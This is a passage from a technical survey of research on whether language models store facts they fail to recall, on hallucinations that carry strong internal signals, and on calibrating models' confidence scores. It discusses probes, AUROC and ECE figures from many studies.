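GPT-5 failed less often when only the direct question, which asks for the bassist, counted. It passed both wordings of that question for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and failed on the other 17%, about half of the 35% it failed when all four questions counted. The remaining failures came from the reverse questions, where it passed both wordings for 74% of encoded facts.

Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer reverse questions, which start from B. Calderon and colleagues found that this disadvantage vanished when the models could choose from four options. Nine of the 13 models then did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Like the answer rankings in Gekhman and colleagues' study, this suggests that a model can recognize an answer that it can't produce. Researchers have commonly taken the difficulty with reverse questions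 to mean instead that the model never learned the link from B to A.

Similarly, Gemini-3-Pro encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but directly recalled them much less often. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% in the first group and 63.3% in the second.

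### How thinking helps

In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Most of these facts require no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that writing about related topics recreates some of the missing context, so a model asked about Oasis's first concert might first recall the band's early days in Manchester and then the name of the club.

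The researchers also considered whether thinking merely makes answers more varied, which would give the model more chances to hit the right one. More variety would raise the number of questions with at least one of eight answers right, but not the number with nearly all eight right. Both numbers rose in the models trained to reason. When the researchers instead prompted the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, only the number with at least one right answer rose, and the answers became less consistent, so extra text doesn't necessarily improve recall.

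The recovery rate is probably somewhat too high. A fact near the threshold can fail one run and pass the next by chance, and the method counts facts that a model gains with thinking but not those it loses. Repeating the test without thinking would show how many of the failed facts pass on a second run anyway.

### Could the passage give the answer away?

A model might also infer the missing entity. The passages average 116 words, and the researchers chose gaps that only one answer fits. A model could guess a local club from a passage about a Manchester band, its members and its first year, without having learned where the band first played.

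Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a language model to discard gaps that were easy to guess and by never allowing thinking in the encoding test. But a model can make a plausible guess without writing out any reasoning, and names of places or events are easier to guess than the name of a little-known bassist.

Gemma3-1B passed the encoding test for just 14.3% of the facts, so a model of its ability can infer at most roughly that share from the passages. This limit doesn't apply to GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro, because a stronger model stores more information about the people and places in a passage and can infer more from it. The small difference between popular and rare facts in Gemini-3-Pro fits the claim that the model stores nearly everything, but it could also arise if the model inferred many of the rare facts from the passages.

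A cleaner control would use passages about events after training, where any success must come from the passage. This matters because Ye and colleagues' classifier often chose the right option in multiple-choice questions about later events, which the weights couldn't contain. Until someone runs such a control, 95 to 98% is better read as an upper estimate of the share of these facts that the strongest models store. The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which most developers include in training, so the share may be lower for facts from other sources.

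### Right answers in the middle layers

A third test looks for the right answer inside the model during the same run in which it answers wrongly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, put 500 PopQA questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a failure when the first token of the right answer was not the model's top choice, ignoring tokens such as punctuation. In each failure, they compared this token with the first tokens of up to eight decoys, which were other answers to the same kind of question. They called the right token readable if it reached a higher score in the middle layers than any of the decoys.

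| Method of reading the layers | Readable share of failures |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Learned correction, similar to the tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| First three methods together | 9.8–16.0% |

With eight decoys, chance would put the right token first about 11% of the time, which is roughly how often the probe with random labels does. The other methods clearly do better, but they often disagree about which failures are readable.

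Beating eight decoys is also much weaker evidence of knowledge than beating every wrong answer the model generates. A model with no information about a person except a Polish-looking name could favour "Warsaw" over eight cities outside Poland. The decoys may not include the wrong answer the model gave. The trained probe may also benefit from learning which answers are common. If "politician" is often the right answer to questions about occupations, the probe can favour it without any information about the person. Training on random labels removes this clue along with everything else.

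Ruscio and Thompson then asked how much the right token lacked at the end. They changed the final hidden state $h$ along $u_a$, the direction that raises the right token's logit:

$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u_a)\,u_a$$

Here $T$ is the median of $h \cdot u_a$ over the model's correct answers. This edit put the right token first in 83 to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%.

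Someone has to know the right answer to choose the direction, and the same edit would presumably put many false answers first as well, so the result isn't evidence that the model almost knew the answer. When Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures that had trailed by similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. They accept that the edit doesn't identify the cause of the error.

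Even with the right first token in place for most of the failures, the full answer was correct in only 30.5 to 38.0% of them. As in the "Adam Smith" and "Adam Levine" example, a correct first token can still lead to the wrong answer. Some of the successes also require no further knowledge, because the answer is only one token long.

Their most convincing evidence of storage comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" instead of "Question:". They found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. When they copied the last token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the layers, the first token of the correct answer became the top prediction in 56 to 89% of cases. A hidden state from a successful run on a different question did this in at most 12%. The models could evidently produce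 these answers, but a trivial change in the prompt stopped them.

(An earlier version of the paper processed the final hidden state incorrectly and concluded that the edit almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. In the corrected version it works in 91% of that model's failures, and the authors have withdrawn their earlier division of models into two groups.)

### What weak commitment says about storage

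When a model can't recall a fact, the chance that it has still stored the fact varies widely between models. By Calderon and colleagues' figures, 93% of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro couldn't recall directly had passed the encoding test, compared with 63% for Gemma3-27B, 36% for Gemma3-4B and 14% for Gemma3-1B. Failure to produce an answer is therefore poor evidence that a large commercial model lacks the fact, but much better evidence that a small one does. Most research on hidden states uses models of a size where failures of storage and failures of recall are both common.

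These shares describe wrong answers, and a model can be fairly strongly committed to a wrong answer. Gemma's 0.761 for "BMW" is an example, and its probe still ranked the right answer first. These studies don't run a storage test on questions grouped by how widely the model spreads its probability, so they can't show whether a model is more or less likely to hold the fact when it is undecided than when it is confidently wrong.

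If the right answer is available for comparison, its probability gives some evidence of whether the model holds the fact. A substantial concept mass suggests partial knowledge, but a probability near zero doesn't show that the fact is missing. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked some correct answers first even though they had probabilities near zero and never appeared in 1,000 samples.

A model may hold a fact even if it fails the encoding test for it. When allowed to think, the models trained to reason could answer all four questions for roughly 5 to 20% of the facts on which they had failed that test. They may have inferred those answers, or the two encoding tasks may have missed facts that the weights contained.

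## Strong internal signals behind false answers

A model can fail to produce a fact it has stored, and it can also commit firmly to an answer that no true fact supports. Researchers call fluent but false output a hallucination, and most detectors rely on hallucinations having weaker internal signals than correct answers.

### How a false answer can resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for one class of errors. Their argument runs as follows:

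1. Models answer factual questions through associations they learned in training. When a model completes a sentence about Obama correctly, information travels from his name to the last token, as in the three-stage account of recall.
2. Some strong associations are misleading. Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text, but Chicago isn't the answer to every question about Obama and a city.
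3. The internal signs of recall therefore show that the model is using a learned association, whether or not it fits the question. They should accompany "Obama was born in Chicago" as much as "Obama was born in Honolulu".

They call these errors associated hallucinations. An unassociated hallucination hardly depends on the subject. For example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston might give Portland as her birthplace, and do the same for many other people it has learned nothing about.

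(To show the Chicago association producing a true answer, they use "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago". Obama actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago, so the association misleads here too.)

### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

To classify a wrong answer, Cheang and colleagues run the model on the same prompt twice, the second time blocking attention from the subject's tokens. They measure the shift between the two output distributions with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which PKS also uses. A large shift means that the answer depended on the subject. They label a wrong answer associated if its shift exceeds the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

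They tested 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Birthplaces, as in the Obama example, were not among them.

| Model | Correct answers | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. The share is much higher for well-known subjects. For Llama, it is about 1% among people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 29% among those with the most.

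The researchers then tested how well several detectors could separate correct answers from each kind of error. Three were probes, which read the hidden state at the subject, the attention paid to the subject, or the hidden state at the last token. The other two used the answer's probability and the subject's page views. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
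|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

(An appendix gives 0.89 instead of 0.81 for Mistral's subject probe on unassociated errors.)

For Llama, the AUROC ranges from 0.48 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations and from 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated ones. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agree gave a similar split, with 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones. A single overall score can hide this difference. Weighting the last-token probe's two results by how common each type of error is gives an AUROC of about 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89, even though the associated hallucinations, about one error in six,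 are hard to detect.

Training a model to decline such questions had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations, with each answer replaced by a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then declined 82% of new prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about as often as it declined prompts it had answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

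### How far the labelling builds in the result

The two groups differ in the model's initial confidence as well as its dependence on the subject, because both affect the size of the shift. Suppose blocking the subject always leaves the model evenly split between two answers. The divergence is then 0.10 nats if the original answer had a probability of 0.9, but 0.005 nats if it had a probability of 0.6. The labelling therefore tends to put confident errors in the associated group and hesitant ones in the unassociated group. This sorting partly explains why answer probability can detect unassociated errors but not associated ones.

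Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels guarantee a strong effect of attention. For independent evidence, they separately corrupted the hidden states of the subject's tokens and of the last token. Both interventions changed the output a lot for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much less for unassociated hallucinations.

This evidence is less independent than it seems. The subject's hidden states can influence the output only through attention from later tokens, which the labelling test blocks. Corrupting the last token doesn't involve this attention, but the researchers again measured the shift in the output, which tends to be larger when the original distribution is sharper.

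Other measurements don't follow so directly from the labels. In Llama's middle layers, the subject's hidden states were about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations than for correct answers, but about the same length for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. At layer 25, the last token's hidden states for two prompts in the same group had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated hallucinations, but 0.5 for unassociated ones. It would also be useful to compare each group of errors with correct answers that shifted by a similar amount when attention was blocked.

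The blocking test also can't show why an answer depends on the subject. The model might have learned a false statement from its training text, confused two people with similar names, or guessed from the nationality a name suggests. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides more direct evidence on misleading associations by measuring how often the entities in a question and its answer occur together. The model's stated confidence and the agreement between ten sampled answers both rose with co-occurrence, even when the answers were wrong. Every detector tested got worse as co-occurrence rose, and most were barely better than chance where it was highest.

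The third step of the argument therefore has decent support, but in a weaker form than "internal states don't reflect truth". On Llama's associated hallucinations, the last-token probe's AUROC is 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is too low to rely on but clearly above chance.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model also held the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied only errors where it demonstrably did. They selected them in three steps:

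1. The model answers a question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling. They keep the question only if all six answers are correct.
2. They ask it again in a different setting. In one, a child wants help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob is taking a hard test on which a pass is enough, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. They keep the questions that the model now gets wrong.
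3. They check whether the model's certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

They measured certainty by the first answer token's probability, by its margin over the runner-up, or by how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The threshold $T^*$ minimizes the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left(\sum_i \mathbb{1}[C(H_i) > t] + \sum_j \mathbb{1}[C(F_j) < t]\right)$$

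Here $C$ is the certainty score, $H_i$ are the wrong answers and $F_j$ the right ones, in equal numbers.

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the certainty threshold. Instruction tuning made the models more certain of their wrong answers. In the child setting, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and about 20% had one of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

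Some errors will exceed any threshold by chance, so the researchers checked whether the same questions produced confident errors in both settings. For Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting produced one in both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Chance therefore doesn't fully explain confident errors, although this overlap doesn't show that they have a different cause from other errors.

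A follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, used more ordinary prompts as well, including instructions to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. Across three base models and four kinds of prompt, the models got 4 to 6% of TriviaQA questions wrong after answering them correctly six times. On Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, it was 7 to 14%. (The second prompt also had one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.)

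With realistic prompts, 9 to 43% of these errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. When certainty was measured by first-token probability, Mistral made confident errors on roughly 0.9% of the TriviaQA questions it could answer and 3.6% of the Natural Questions ones. These shares are small, but the model would have passed a test of its knowledge on these questions.

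Simhi and colleagues checked how they had sorted the errors by pushing the model's internal states from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21% of errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly and 5 to 7% of errors on questions it had always failed. The difference supports the claim that the right answers were available to the model in the first group, although most errors in that group remained.

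Simhi and colleagues also compared ways of getting a model to abstain. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Linear probes on the hidden states did only slightly worse on confident errors, and giving those errors more weight in training improved the probes further. These results count against a general claim that hidden states can't expose confident errors. However, the errors differ from those in Cheang and colleagues' study, because Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers, which excluded cases where the model had learned something false.

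### Distance from learned facts

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) are more optimistic about hidden states in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, and those starting points are its basin. In their account, learning a fact creates a basin, so differently worded questions about the fact lead to similar hidden states. If the model never learned the fact, the hidden state ends up far from all the learned basins. The output layer can still produce a sharp distribution from that state, so low entropy doesn't show that the model has learned the fact.

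To control what the model knew, they invented 1,600 identifiers such as E000836, gave each a five-digit code, and taught the pairs to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each identifier $i$, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from several wordings of the question to get a centre $m_i$. The score for a new question $x$ is its distance to the nearest centre:

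$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert_2$$

where $h(x)$ is the hidden state just before the first digit. They call this the geometric margin, but it is unrelated to the margin between two probabilities.

The average distance was 22 for learned identifiers, 35 for learned ones in a new wording, and 133 for identifiers the model had never seen. Entropy was close to zero in about 13% of answers about unseen identifiers. Over 450 questions, including some with a code in the prompt, distance had an AUROC of 0.993 and entropy had an AUROC of 0.968.

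Liang and colleagues emphasize that an entropy threshold would have to reject 99.5% of the correct answers to catch all 100 answers about unseen identifiers, while a distance threshold would reject none. This comparison depends entirely on the single most confident error. The AUROCs on the same questions were much closer, at 0.981 for entropy and 1.000 for distance.

They then tested 196 ordinary questions about capitals, languages and continents without any extra training. Distance had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy. However, they had built the centres from the 149 questions that the model answered correctly, so the method as tested requires knowing in advance which answers are right. Each of these questions had a centre made from its own hidden states, while the wrongly answered ones had none. This would produce a large difference in distance even if hidden states contained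 no information about correctness. Building centres for the wrong answers too would show how much of the result reflects correctness.

Results on new kinds of question avoid this problem and are much weaker. When the centres came from capitals only, the AUROC was 0.171 for languages and 0.528 for continents, but 0.849 for the two together. The combined figure must be this high because the distances separate language questions from continent questions, and the model answered one kind more accurately than the other. A small network trained on capitals to predict the distance did better, but it reached only 0.620 on continents, compared with 0.512 for entropy.

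Distance also depends on how the model learned a fact. When Liang and colleagues taught a model all 1,600 codes with a single wording, it learned them almost perfectly in that wording, but the AUROC for distance fell to between 0.31 and 0.65. The value depended on which parts of the model LoRA changed and how large its additions were. A model can therefore have learned a fact without having the clear basin that is meant to indicate it.

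Their evidence that output entropy misses many errors is more convincing. They asked 12 instruction-tuned models 1,500 TriviaQA questions and counted the wrong answers with an entropy below 0.1. In the Qwen2.5 family, such answers rose from 0.3% of errors at 0.5 billion parameters to 21% at 14 billion. The larger model made fewer errors, so the share of all questions rose less, from about 0.2% to 6.8%. Size isn't the only factor, because Mistral-7B reached 20% and Falcon3-10B only 6%.

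They explain the trend by the gap between the two highest logits. Entropy falls below 0.1 when this gap exceeds some value $\Delta^*$, which is around 5. If the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$, the share of confident errors is

$$C \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^*}{\bar\Delta}\right)$$

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, $\Delta^*$ was 4.75 and $\bar\Delta$ was 3.01, so the formula gives 21%, close to the measured share. The formula describes how sharper outputs produce more confident errors, but it does not show whether the model had learned the facts.

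### Where the accounts conflict

Cheang and colleagues trace confident errors to something the model has learned, whereas Liang and colleagues attribute them to gaps in its knowledge. Other work, which describes hallucination in terms of attractors, is closer to the first view. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) proposes that false answers have their own stable basins among the model's hidden states. Correct and false answers could start from the same hidden state and diverge after one sampled token, and disturbing a single step trapped the model in a false answer in 87.5% of cases. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that such regions can form when attention is spread almost evenly over the text, because each layer then confines the hidden state to a smaller region than the previous layer did.

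Liang and colleagues' data also include cases that a simple absence of basins doesn't explain. Of 60 unseen identifiers, 31 ended up in the basin of a learned identifier as the model wrote out the code, and their average entropy was lower than that of the others (0.16 against 0.44). Similar names seem to be one cause. For example, a question about E002050 moved the model towards E001050. This resembles an associated hallucination, since a learned link supplies the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues also concede that a common misconception can have a well-formed basin, so being close to its centre would not show that the answer is true.

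The accounts are easier to reconcile if each applies to a different kind of error. The attractor-basin account best fits questions about things the model never learned, which resemble unassociated hallucinations. Even there, Cheang and colleagues found that answer probability usually signals the error, so distance matters mainly for the minority of cases with sharp outputs. Their own argument covers misleading associations, while Simhi and colleagues' experiments cover right answers that a change of prompt displaces. These last two kinds of error can overlap, because a model that answers "Chicago" through a misleading association may also be able to answer "Honolulu" under a different prompt. Neither study tested for both properties.

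The measurements disagree less than the accounts' opposite predictions would suggest. Liang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.54 for entropy and 0.75 for a linear probe on confident errors in TriviaQA. The probe's score is not far above the 0.69 that Cheang and colleagues found for associated hallucinations in Llama. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a probe that learns which changes between layers matter reached 0.729 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, while token probabilities reached 0.54. Five other methods based on internal states stayed near chance.

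Liang and colleagues conclude from their AUROC of 0.75 that about 25% of confident hallucinations have no internal signal. That doesn't follow, because the AUROC could be the same if every error had a weak signal or if some had a strong signal and others had none.

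## When a commitment score can be read as a chance of being right

An AUROC of 0.75 doesn't show how often an answer with a score of 0.8 is right. One can read a score $s$ as a probability only if a share $s$ of all answers with that score are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = s$$

Raw commitment scores seldom match the model's chance of being right, so researchers fit a formula that converts them into probabilities. To fit it, they need questions with graded answers, and the formula works only for new questions that resemble those.

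### Fitting a mapping

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits $z$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p = \text{softmax}(z/T)$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fitted $T$ for GPT-4o on 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA, which they had converted to multiple choice with four options. The best value was 4.1, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.57 if the other three options share the remainder equally.

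Platt scaling works for any single number, such as a probe's output:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

With a positive $a$, it keeps questions in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. The GPT-4o paper makes the same claim for temperature scaling, but temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the order only when there are two options. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.82, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, and another has 0.69, 0.31 and two near zero. With $T = 2$, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.60, so the second question now ranks above the first.

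### From easy questions to hard ones

Suppose 60% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones have a high score ($s = 1$), and the rest have a low score ($s = 0$). The model gets 80% of 1,000 easy questions right, and fitting Platt scaling on them gives $p = \sigma(1.79s + 0.69)$. The model then answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 30% right.

| Questions | Score | Right | Wrong | Actual accuracy | Fitted probability |
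|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | High | 480 | 40 | 92% | 92% |
| Easy | Low | 320 | 160 | 67% | 67% |
| Hard | High | 180 | 140 | 56% | 92% |
| Hard | Low | 120 | 560 | 18% | 67% |

The AUROC is 0.70 for both groups, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.45. On average, the mapping predicts 75% accuracy on the hard questions. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \log\frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

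The first term on the right is the same for easy and hard questions. The second falls from 1.39 to −0.85, but the mapping still contains the old value. Subtracting the difference, 2.23, from $b$ would correct the mapping, but that requires grading some hard questions to estimate the model's accuracy on them. If the hard questions also produce more confident errors, such as associated hallucinations, the first term changes too and adjusting $b$ isn't enough.

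*EarlyCommit* (2026) measures calibration in a robot that picks out an object before the speaker has finished the command. With a temperature fitted on the training commands, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.001 on clean commands and 0.070 on unseen kinds of wording. With a temperature fitted on a separate pool of commands, ECE was 0.009 on clean commands and 0.026 on unseen wording. The second temperature also softened the probabilities, which lowered the robot's rate of correct early choices by 6 percentage points.

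Training a more elaborate estimator for longer can make the problem worse. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a whole language model to output the chance that a given answer is right. Its error on the training questions kept falling, but its Brier score on other kinds of question rose from 0.184 to 0.258, slightly worse than always predicting 0.5.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy may also teach it to report its commitment instead. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual multiple-choice questions right. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were, which is commitment. The ability to track commitment appeared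 early in training and carried over to new datasets, while the ability to track accuracy came later and remained limited to questions close to the training data. A model that has learned to estimate its accuracy on one subject may therefore still report high confidence in a wrong answer on another if it is strongly committed to that answer.

### Published calibration errors

The table compares ECE for several scores. The figures for stated confidence and answer-token probability come from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) and *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026). The question-only probe is the student from Kale's distillation study.

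| Score | Models and questions | ECE | AUROC | Needs the right answer to the new question | Needs other graded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept mass | Qwen and Llama, short answers | 0.023–0.096 | 0.82–0.94 | Yes | No |
| Option probability, temperature-scaled | GPT-4o, SimpleQA with four options | 0.046 | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| Question-only probe | Five open models, factual questions | 0.133 | 0.731 | No | Yes |
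| Internal Confidence | Three open models, three datasets | 0.031–0.265 | 0.54–0.72 | No | No |
| Answer-token probability | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.76 | No | No |
| Stated confidence, error-correction study | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.13 | 0.74 | No | No |
| Stated confidence, in words | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.12 | 0.71 | No | No |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 9 | Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.17 | 0.68 | No | No |

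Concept mass has the most consistently low calibration error, but Yeom and colleagues compute it from the right answer, which makes good calibration almost automatic. The model that answers "Chicago" 90% of the time and "Honolulu" 8% of the time gives the right answer, "Honolulu", a concept mass of 0.08, and 8% of its sampled answers are right. The two numbers would match for any model, however little it knew. The remaining error comes from greedy decoding, answers that share a first token, and grading mistakes. An observer who didn't know the right answer would instead see the score for "Chicago", which is 0.9.

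*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a constant score can also have a low ECE, most easily when accuracy is high. Gemma's accuracy in the error-correction study was 75.5%, so a constant score of 0.755 would have had an ECE of zero. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.13, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.20.

Those two figures are among the few in the table that come from the same answers. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but slightly worse at ranking the answers. The values for Internal Confidence, which Chen and colleagues designed to work without training, vary so much that one couldn't trust its numbers on a new dataset without grading some answers first.

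GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.90 may not be typical. In a later study that also used four-option SimpleQA questions, Kumaran found AUROCs of at most 0.80 for the same kind of score in every model tested, including GPT-4o.

### Calibration after post-training

Researchers have long linked poor calibration to post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback that turn a base model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes work from 2022 to 2025 that found next-token probabilities were well calibrated in base models but much less so after post-training. Work from 2023 identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. It also found that tuned models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though later work found that their stated confidence was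 also too high.

More recent evidence suggests that the format of a conversation also affects how confident a model is in an answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are considerably more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The error-correction study found a related bias in Gemma 3 27B, which was strongly inclined to approve its own answers but less inclined to approve wrong answers it hadn't written.

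GPT-4o's temperature of 4.1 and Gemma's ECE of 0.20 show that some tuned models still had badly calibrated probabilities in tests published in 2026. The two studies didn't measure the base versions, so they can't show how much of the error post-training caused. Part of the error probably comes from the sharpening described in "How probability concentrates on one answer when the model starts to reply".

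Developers can also train for calibration directly. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes one such method, in which a model states its confidence $c$ along with each answer. In the form that Xu and colleagues give, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and one with a stated confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $c = p$, so honest confidence pays.

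Xu and colleagues compared confidence trained in this way with their separate estimator, which reads the hidden state at the end of the response. When they stopped training before it overfitted, the estimator's AUROC was 0.161 higher on questions like those in training and 0.078 higher on others. Its Brier score was lower by 0.049 and 0.020. Even after training for calibration, the stated number therefore left out usable information. (The training questions were from HotpotQA and came with passages to read, so the comparison wasn't purely closed-book.)

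### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

A model asked to rate its confidence in an answer could work out the rating at that point or reuse something it computed while answering. Most of the recent evidence comes from studies led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind, which also develops the Gemma models those studies use most.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, the prompt contained, in order, a TriviaQA question, Gemma 3 27B's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model gave its rating. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the instructions, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

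Kumaran and colleagues added a high- or low-confidence direction to Gemma's hidden state at different positions. Adding it at the line break changed the confidence rating most at layers 21 to 25, and adding it at the final colon changed the rating most at layers 30 to 35. Adding it one token after the line break had no effect. They also copied the line-break state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one, and the rating fell even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Gemma had therefore evaluated the answer before it reached the request for a rating.

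They traced the route with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Blocking attention to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking a control token. Most ratings stayed the same in both cases, so the line break is only one of the places where the assessment is stored. With the longer prompt, blocking the same connection had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the more than 100 tokens in between.

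Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a probe at the line break explained 38%. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model just reports how probable its words were. However, the comparison favors the probe, which uses thousands of numbers rather than six.

The 38% also concerns what the model will state, not whether it is right. Average token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The assessment contains more than token probability does, but the extra content didn't make the stated number predict correctness better.

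### Finding and correcting errors

The error-correction study tested whether the same assessment helps a model detect its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, rated its confidence, judged whether each answer was correct, and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It flagged roughly 570 wrong answers and 110 right ones as errors. A flag was therefore good evidence of a mistake, but Gemma missed about two thirds of its mistakes.

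Kumaran and colleagues then looked at which signals predicted what the model would do. The AUROCs below are for wrong answers only.

| What the signal had to predict | Token probability | Stated confidence | Best combination of outputs | Probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model flags the error | 0.481 | 0.737 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer is right | – | – | 0.475 | 0.614 |

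The 0.958 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. All the answers in that test are wrong, so the probe is predicting the model's verdict on each answer, not whether the answer is correct. That verdict should be fairly predictable, because the model computes it from the same hidden states the probe reads.

The 0.614 is more interesting because it does concern correctness. The hidden state contained some information about whether a second attempt would succeed that was missing from the outputs, though the signal was weak. When Gemma changed an answer, the new answer was correct about 28 to 40% of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the first one.

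The researchers interpret these results through a theory of human confidence in which people make a choice and then evaluate it separately. They argue that token probabilities alone can't reveal errors, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer. But that answer can have a probability of only 0.4, which makes it more likely wrong than right, and a simple threshold would flag it. Their data are stronger evidence than this argument, since average token probability was useless for predicting which errors Gemma would flag. The data don't rule out that a better summary of the output distribution would predict them better.

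### An estimate of truth or a readiness to commit

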